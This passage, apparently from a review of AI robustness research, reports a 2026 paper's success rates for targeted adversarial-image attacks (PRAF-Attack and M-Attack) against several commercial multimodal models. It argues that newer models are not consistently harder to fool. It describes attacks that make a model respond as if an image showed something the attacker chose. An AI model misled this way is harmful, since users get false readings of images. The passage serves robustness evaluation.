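None of these text experiments includes a model newer than GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Work on images gives some idea of how much this matters. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested altered images on commercial models that accept both images and text. The attacks were targeted, meaning the model had to respond as if the image showed something the attacker had chosen. The table gives success rates for PRAF-Attack, which the paper introduces, and the earlier M-Attack.

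| Victim | PRAF-Attack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 29.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 25.5% | 5.7% |
| Claude 4.6 | 25.0% | 9.3% |
| Claude 4.7 | 30.7% | 13.2% |

PRAF-Attack succeeded a third as often against OpenAI's newer model as against GPT-4o, and M-Attack less than a tenth as often. But Google's newer model was only slightly more resistant than its older one, and Anthropic's newer model was slightly less resistant than its older one. Newer models are therefore not always harder to fool, and one cannot predict the success rate on a current model by scaling down the rate on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o by a fixed amount.
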